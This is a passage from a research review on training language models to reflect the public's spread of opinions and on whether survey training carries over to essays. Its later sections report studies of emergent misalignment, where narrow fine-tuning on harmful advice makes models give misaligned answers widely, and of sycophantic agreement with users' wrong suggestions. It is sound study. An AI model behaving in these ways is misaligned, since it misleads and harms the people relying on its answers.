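The distributional model is harder to defend when a single student asks for an essay. About one student in 26 would get an essay against any increase in spending, with no sign that another draw would have argued the opposite. The model's advantage appears only across many students, because their essays wouldn't all argue the same side. If a model always argued the majority view, every essay would take a position that only 54 per cent of the public supports.

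An essay that describes the split lets each student see the alternatives. The main risk is false balance, where a weak position gets as much space as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. The survey measures only support, though, and a popular claim about what school spending achieves may still be wrong. If the student wants a persuasive essay for a particular side, steerability, the model's ability to take the requested side, matters more than matching the public's split or covering every position.

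Random variation is a clear disadvantage in advice. A town councillor who asks twice how to spend a budget surplus could get opposite recommendations for reasons unrelated to the town. Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for advice because it encourages people to deliberate. But a list of views may not help someone who needs a decision, and neither would the strict neutrality that many assistants learn. A steerable model could work from the councillor's own priorities, though it might then stop mentioning other views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints after a user revealed a belief.

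People also differ in the kind of answer they want. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among a balanced answer, two answers with opposing values and a model's default answer. Preferences varied widely within every country, but almost all the English answers from 21 models fell in a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

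One remedy in that study was to ask a model for four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one answer based on traditional values was 60 per cent, up from 15 per cent when the answers were sampled separately. A student could similarly get four short essays on education spending, one for each position, instead of a single essay that takes one position at random.

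### Training the mix of stances in text

Developers who have decided what they want can train the text directly. For the Overton kind, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several viewpoints in one answer. For the distributional kind, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which subtracts a penalty from the usual reward:

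Penalty = (1/*η*) × Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

The sum is the KL divergence again, with *p* as the share of the model's answers that express a stance and *q* as the developer's target share. A smaller *η* makes the penalty stronger. On the education question, the sum is 0 for a model that matches the public and 0.62 (ln(1/0.538)) for one that always argues the majority view. If the model dropped the view held by 3.9 per cent and kept the others in proportion, the sum would be 0.04, so the penalty does little to stop a model from dropping a small minority's view.

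In theory, the penalty changes how often each position appears but not how the model argues for it. For a single prompt, the ideal share of each position is proportional to *r*^(1−*α*) × *q*^*α*, where *r* is its share after reward training alone, *q* is its target share and *α* = *β*/(*β* + *η*). As before, *β* sets how much the reward counts. With the researchers' settings of *β* = 100 and *η* = 1, if reward training alone would produce 99 per cent of essays for one side and the target is 54 per cent, the ideal share is about 55 per cent.

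The model writes eight answers to each of eight prompts before every update. One judge picks out the prompts that involve the value in question, and another rates the stance of each answer to them from 1 to 7. The program keeps a running tally of roughly the last 256 ratings and adds ln(target share/recent share) to each answer's reward. If a quarter of the answers should take a certain stance and only a tenth have done so recently, the next answer that takes it gets a bonus of 0.92. If half have done so, its reward falls by 0.69.

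The tally pools the ratings across prompts, because estimating a separate distribution for each prompt would take many more samples. Dierking and colleagues also argue that the overall mix matters more to users than variation between repeated answers to one request. But a model can match the overall mix while answering every question one-sidedly. For example, it could always support more money for schools and always oppose more for hospitals. Survey training needs a separate tally for each question, because the public may be far more divided about hospitals than about schools.

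The preliminary results come from two training runs. Divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 on questions about hierarchy and from 1.12 to 0.67 on questions about individualism. In both runs, the model also learned to favour one side of a different value, as the reward intended. The researchers chose the targets themselves instead of using survey results, and gave no weight to the balanced rating of 4. The training therefore penalised balanced answers, which fell from 24 to 14 per cent on the individualism questions. A developer who wanted every essay to describe the split would need a very different target.

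### Drawing a belief before writing

Stance-distribution matching trains on written answers, so it doesn't depend on transfer from survey letters. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, instead make the survey answer the first step in writing. Their method, group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO), has the model state a belief, such as "a top priority", and then write a reply that supports it. The probability of a reply is then:

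*P*(reply) = Σ *P*(belief) × *P*(reply given belief)

One part of GDPO's training adjusts the probability of each belief to match the group's survey answers. The other part compares two replies and favours the one that fits the stated belief. Ordinary DPO has difficulty with a divided group because one person's preferred reply is another's rejected one, and the majority's preference tends to win. GDPO avoids this conflict by applying each preference only after the belief it goes with.

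Yao and colleagues tested the method on questions from international surveys, with replies written by GPT-3.5. For American answers and the small model Pythia-2.8B, the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's stated beliefs and the public's was 0.068 after GDPO, 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.352 after DPO.

These distances cover only the stated beliefs. GPT-4o checked the replies and found the model's stated belief in just 58 per cent of those from the GDPO model and 47 per cent of those from each of the other methods. A model could therefore state "a top priority" 54 per cent of the time and still write essays with a quite different mix of positions.

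GDPO also needs more data than a survey provides. Pew's results give each belief and the share of respondents who hold it, but someone has to write replies for every option. The larger American training set had 176,905 examples, based on 469 survey questions. The method also requires a separate model for each group.

### What counts as failed transfer

Whether survey training has failed to reach a model's essays depends on which behaviour the researcher expected.

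| Expected behaviour | Evidence of transfer | Failed transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One position per essay, in proportion | The mix of positions moves towards the public's shares | The mix stays the same or moves away |
| A description of the split | Essays cover more of the public's positions or weight them more accurately | Coverage and weights don't improve |
| The perspective of a named group | Essays move closer to that group's answers | Essays ignore the group or exaggerate its views |
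| The majority view | More essays argue for it | The share doesn't rise |
| Neutrality | None from the essays alone | None from the essays alone |

Transfer can be partial. If 90 out of 100 essays from an untuned model took the top-priority position and 70 out of 100 from the trained model did, the share would have moved more than halfway to the public's 54%, but a clear difference would remain.

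The developer wants neutral essays to stay the same, so an unchanged essay is a success for the product but provides no evidence about transfer. The researcher would need another measure, such as the probabilities the model assigns to matched paragraphs for each side. One possible explanation of Jo's null result is that the essays were balanced both before and after training. That would count as failed transfer by the distributional standard, but not necessarily by the Overton one.

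## Why some choice training reaches free text and some does not

The effects of choice training on free text range from no visible change to a large shift towards the trained side. The table lists the main experiments, ending with one on written answers for comparison. It leaves out SubPOP and the national survey models because their developers did not test free text.

| Experiment | Model | Trained answer | Target | Subject | Later test | Result |
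|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo, survey | Llama-3.2, 1B | Letter | Public's spread | Politics and society | Two political prompts, replies read but not rated | No visible change |
| Jo, game show | Llama-3.2, 1B | A few words | Spread of answers | Everyday knowledge | Same prompts, plus six others | Shorter replies, worse stories and jokes |
| Dierking and colleagues, values | Llama-3.1, 8B or larger | Option sentence | One side | Everyday decisions | Short opinions, rated by a judge | Moved 70% of the way from balance to the trained end |
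| Dierking and colleagues, Pew | Llama-3.1, 8B or larger | Option sentence | One side | Politics and religion | No free text | Unknown |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | Letter | Simulated assembly's votes | Preferred outcomes | Open questions, compared with the model's own rankings | Slightly less consistent |
| Bozoukov and colleagues | Gemma-2, 9B | Choice of gamble | One side | Risk | Short questions about itself | Answers matched the training |
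| Plunkett and colleagues | GPT-4o | Letter | Invented characters' preferences | Homes and products | Five reported weights | Correlation with choices rose from 0.10 to 0.54 |
| Dhoot and colleagues | Qwen and Gemma | Worked answers or comparisons | Moderate caution | Gambles | Decisions in new formats | Weak in Qwen, better in Gemma |
| Terry | Qwen2.5, 32B | Team name | One region's teams | Sport | Political ratings and explanations | Ratings shifted, but not along party lines |
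| Graham and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Full written answer | One side | Economics | Written answers on other subjects | Opposite copies about 35% of the scale apart on average |

The clearest null result is from Jo's survey training, and the clearest positive result is from the value training by Dierking and colleagues. The two experiments differ in every column of the table, in how closely the test prompts resembled the training prompts, and in how precisely the researchers measured stance. Comparing them alone can't show which difference matters, but the other experiments rule out some simple answers.

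### Letters, words and sentences

Training a model to answer with option sentences might affect its writing more than training it to answer with letters, because the sentences are themselves prose. Jo's two experiments fit this explanation. Both trained the same small model to match the spread of human answers, one using about 1,050 survey questions and the other 870 game-show questions. Only the game-show training, which used words instead of letters, changed the model's replies. Besides changing in length, they included more stories about a girl in a village and a wider variety of jokes.

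This is the closest in the table to a controlled comparison, but the subject changed along with the answer format, and a change in style does not by itself show a change in opinion.

Plunkett and colleagues' result doesn't fit so well, because training on letters alone improved their models' reports of numerical weights.

Dierking and colleagues show that training on sentences can also affect which letter a model chooses. They trained twelve copies of Llama-3.1 on option sentences and tested them on multiple-choice questions answered with letters, and all twelve moved to the trained side. Some had almost stopped answering with letters. The combined probability of the two letters was 0.91 to 0.95 in the untrained model but close to zero in three copies. But even the six copies that kept it at 0.80 or higher could follow instructions to take either side on less than 1 per cent of the questions.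 None of the teams trained one model on letters and a matching model on sentences for the same questions, so we don't know whether letter training would affect sentences as easily.

### One side or a spread of answers

A model has fewer shortcuts when each training question has one right answer. Jo's model could get much closer to the public's answers just by becoming less confident. In the value training, each question had one right answer and appeared with its options in both orders. A model that ignored the content of the options could do no better than give each a probability of one half. To improve on that, the model had to learn something about what the options meant.

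A one-sided target also keeps pushing the model after a distribution target would have stopped.

This explanation fits the two clearest results and the risk experiment, but two other experiments are evidence against it as a general rule. Jo's game-show model had a distribution target, and its writing still changed. Terry's models had one-sided targets, but their political ratings didn't move in the expected directions. Plunkett and colleagues' data contained 100 characters with unrelated preferences, which would largely cancel out in an average. The models could still learn these preferences because each prompt named the character. So a mixture of preferences may carry over if the prompt identifies who holds them.

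A divided dataset can also become a one-sided target during training. When Dierking and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons that favoured one side 75 per cent of the time, they gave the majority's answer the higher score on most questions. The language model then learned from those scores as if there had been little disagreement. With a 55/45 split, the scores typically differed by 0.01 or less. Jo's method used the survey shares themselves as the target, so it had no such step.

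A one-sided target also makes a change in free text easier to measure, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the training itself.

### Everyday and contested subjects

Assistants are more reluctant to take sides on the death penalty than on holiday itineraries, which could explain why value training reached free text and Jo's survey training didn't. *The Neutral Mask* gives some reason to think ordinary assistant training hides political leanings without removing them. But no experiment in the table trained a model on political choices and then rated its political essays.

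Dierking and colleagues think the political signal was also harder to learn and generalise, because before the training Llama-3.1 could match answers to both sides on only 13 per cent of the political questions, compared with 76 per cent of the value questions. If so, a weaker effect on political essays might be due to the model's poor understanding of the two groups, and not just its reluctance to state opinions.

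Neutral answers are common outside party politics too. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) asked small models direct questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important religion is. Llama-3.2 3B refused 10 per cent of the time when the prompt gave it a nationality and 30 per cent when it gave a detailed cultural profile. About 40 per cent of Qwen's answers were a 5 or a 6 out of 10. Whether a subject is everyday or political is therefore only a rough guide to how strongly the neutrality norm applies.

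Training can change a model's free text even on political subjects. Graham and colleagues changed GPT-4.1's answers on criminal justice and other contested subjects by training it on written economics. Unlike the Pew training, which only showed which position to pick, this training showed the model how to argue for one.

### Model size

Model size may matter, but it doesn't explain all the results. The smallest model in the table gave the clearest null result, and larger models may connect related opinions better. But Jo's game-show model was equally small and its writing changed, while Terry's model, with 32 billion weights, showed no consistent political shift. The model family made a large difference in Dhoot and colleagues' experiment.

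The best evidence on size comes from training on written answers. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama and two Qwen models on advice that was appropriate in its original context but harmful in others. They used one dataset to train the models to select farm animals by sex, then asked them about people and workplaces. The table shows how many answers a judge called misaligned after training on the matching dataset.

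| Model | Gender equality | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.2% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.6% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.1% | 28.2% |

All the rates were below 4 per cent before training. Both Llama models changed more than both Qwen models, and the larger model in each family did not consistently change more. These models cover a narrow range of sizes, so the results don't rule out a larger difference between a model with 1 billion weights and GPT-4.1.

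Training settings also vary with size. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Jo tried rates of 0.00005 and 0.0001, while Dierking and colleagues used 0.000007 for Llama-3.1. Jo also used more training questions than they used for any one copy of their model. The best learning rate depends on the model and on how many examples go into each update, so these figures don't establish which training was stronger. But they make it less likely that Jo's model failed to change only because the training was too weak.

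### How closely the test resembles the training

Dierking and colleagues kept the questionnaire introduction in their free-text prompts, and some questions in the risk experiment still offered a choice. Jo, by contrast, asked ordinary chat questions. In these cases, the effect was clearest when the test looked most like the training.

Dierking and colleagues think that training changed how the model handles the underlying value, partly because the effect was just as strong on work and family, topics which the training data did not cover. That is plausible, but the model may apply the value only when given the questionnaire.

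Bakman and colleagues offer a possible mechanism for this limited transfer. In the untuned models, questions about people and workplaces produced internal activity similar to that of the farming questions, possibly because the questions had the same structure. Training then shifted the activity for both in a similar direction. Shifting a question's internal activity along that direction triggered the harmful behaviour. Rewording the privacy questions reduced harmful answers but didn't eliminate them, so the similarity wasn't due only to shared words.

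Graham and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because their economics training also affected consumer preferences and taste. But their training examples and test prompts were all questions with written answers, so training and testing differed much more in subject than in format.

### What the tests could detect

The results may differ less than they appear to, because Jo read the replies without rating them and could have missed a modest political shift.

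If Jo's model had shifted as strongly as the model in the value experiment, it would have argued firmly for one side in most of its 200 political replies, and that would have been hard to miss. But we would not expect the public's spread of answers to produce such a strong shift. A more sensitive test might have found a change in Jo's model, but the two experiments still wouldn't be equivalent.

Nor would greater sensitivity help with Mazeika and colleagues' test, which never compared the model's text with the assembly's preferences.

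### Emergent misalignment and general personas

Research on harmful training data suggests why narrow training can change a model's behaviour so broadly. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first found this in models trained to write insecure code, and other researchers later produced it with bad medical, financial and sports advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on these kinds of advice. When prompted on other subjects, 27 to 35 per cent of the models' answers were coherent but seriously misaligned.

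One explanation is that the model adopts a general persona, a consistent kind of character such as a reckless adviser. To learn a narrower rule, such as giving reckless advice only about medicine, the model would need both the reckless behaviour and a way to limit it to medical questions. The training data contain only medical questions, so the training doesn't penalise a model that is reckless everywhere. Graham and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues showing that the general persona is the easier solution. They also cite studies that found internal features associated with personas and showed that these features help cause the misalignment.

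Graham and colleagues' models sometimes behaved as if they had learned a character and not just a political side. The researchers trained one copy to answer questions about music like a snobbish professor who preferred classical music. It gave right-leaning answers on race and transgender people, where academic language could make taboo claims sound respectable, but left-leaning answers on the environment and relationships. The researchers suggest that such a professor is neither clearly left-wing nor clearly right-wing. However, they consider the cause of the wider effect unresolved. Another explanation they mention is that a model stores many features in the same internal space, so strengthening one can strengthen others without the model learning any character.

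Bakman and colleagues found much narrower transfer. After training on farming, privacy or physical risk, their models gave misaligned answers to no more than 2 per cent of the questions in a standard test for emergent misalignment. This may be because their training answers were reasonable in context. Advice on breeding cattle is much weaker evidence of the adviser's character than a long series of dangerous medical recommendations.

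### Whether letters reveal a persona

One answer letter is weak evidence about who would give it, but many together can be strong evidence. Suppose 80 per cent of conservatives and 30 per cent of liberals would choose the trained answer to each of ten survey questions. One such answer multiplies the odds that the author is conservative rather than liberal by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If the answers are independent within each group, all ten multiply the odds by about 18,000. The answers are only letters, so the political words all come from the questions and options in the prompts.

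A distribution target provides much less evidence. In a public with equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, 55 per cent would choose the same answer. Ten answers in those proportions would multiply the odds of a conservative author by:

(0.8/0.3)^5.5 × (0.2/0.7)^4.5 ≈ 0.8

Jo's training target barely favours either side. Under the persona explanation, this is a more likely reason for Jo's null result than the use of letters as answers. The explanation also predicts that training on letters could affect essays if the letters consistently gave one side's answers.

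But training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the error, not by inferring the most likely author. When the answers are letters, the model could learn only a rule for choosing options. The risk experiments suggest that it can also learn something more general, since models trained only on choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

Terry's training data pointed less clearly to one character. The southern answers all named teams from the same region, but they included 99 different answers to a question about one favourite team, which no single fan would give. In the closest comparison, the music experiment, Graham and colleagues used 100 answers that also had regional and cultural associations, and these moved GPT-4.1 clearly to the left or right. Those answers were written replies rather than bare names, so each gave more evidence of a character, but the two experiments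 also used different models and topics.

### Shared parts inside the model

If the same internal parts control both a model's choices and its essays, training on choices could change the essays. Several studies support parts of this idea. Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads that contributed most to misalignment in their three models. Attention heads are components that pass information between positions in the text. Three of the 368 candidate heads were among the top five in every model. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the untuned model's output.

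| Training advice | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Different training subjects can therefore change free text partly through the same components. The figures come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All the training answers were written advice, so the experiment doesn't show that letter training would change the same heads.

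Dang and colleagues found links between a model's values without any fine-tuning. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between two written responses to a situation, such as a traditional and a secular one, and added that difference to its activity while it chose between lettered answers. This shifted its choices, so information from written responses can affect which letter a model picks. It also shifted choices about other values, in a pattern similar to the correlations between people's survey answers. Training a model on one value might therefore change others, but the team measured the effects only on letter choices.

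In September 2026, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* gave more direct evidence that multiple-choice and free-form answers share components. The researchers took multiple-choice science questions that a model normally answered correctly but got wrong after the user suggested a wrong answer. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a prompt without the suggestion, and measured how far this restored the original answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small group of early heads carried the suggestion, which began to affect the final position in the prompt at about layer 12 of 32. The model settled on an answer later, from layer 17 onwards. When the researchers repeated the test on trivia questions without answer options, eight of the ten most important heads were the same, and the effects of the early heads in the two formats correlated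 at 0.85.

These heads carry an opinion from the user's message to the place where the model produces its answer. After survey training, the opinion is in the model's weights, and an ordinary essay request contains no stated opinion for the heads to pass on. The free-form test also used factual questions and measured only the first token of the answer. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", without suggesting an answer, a different set of heads made the model change its mind, so a trained opinion may use yet another set.
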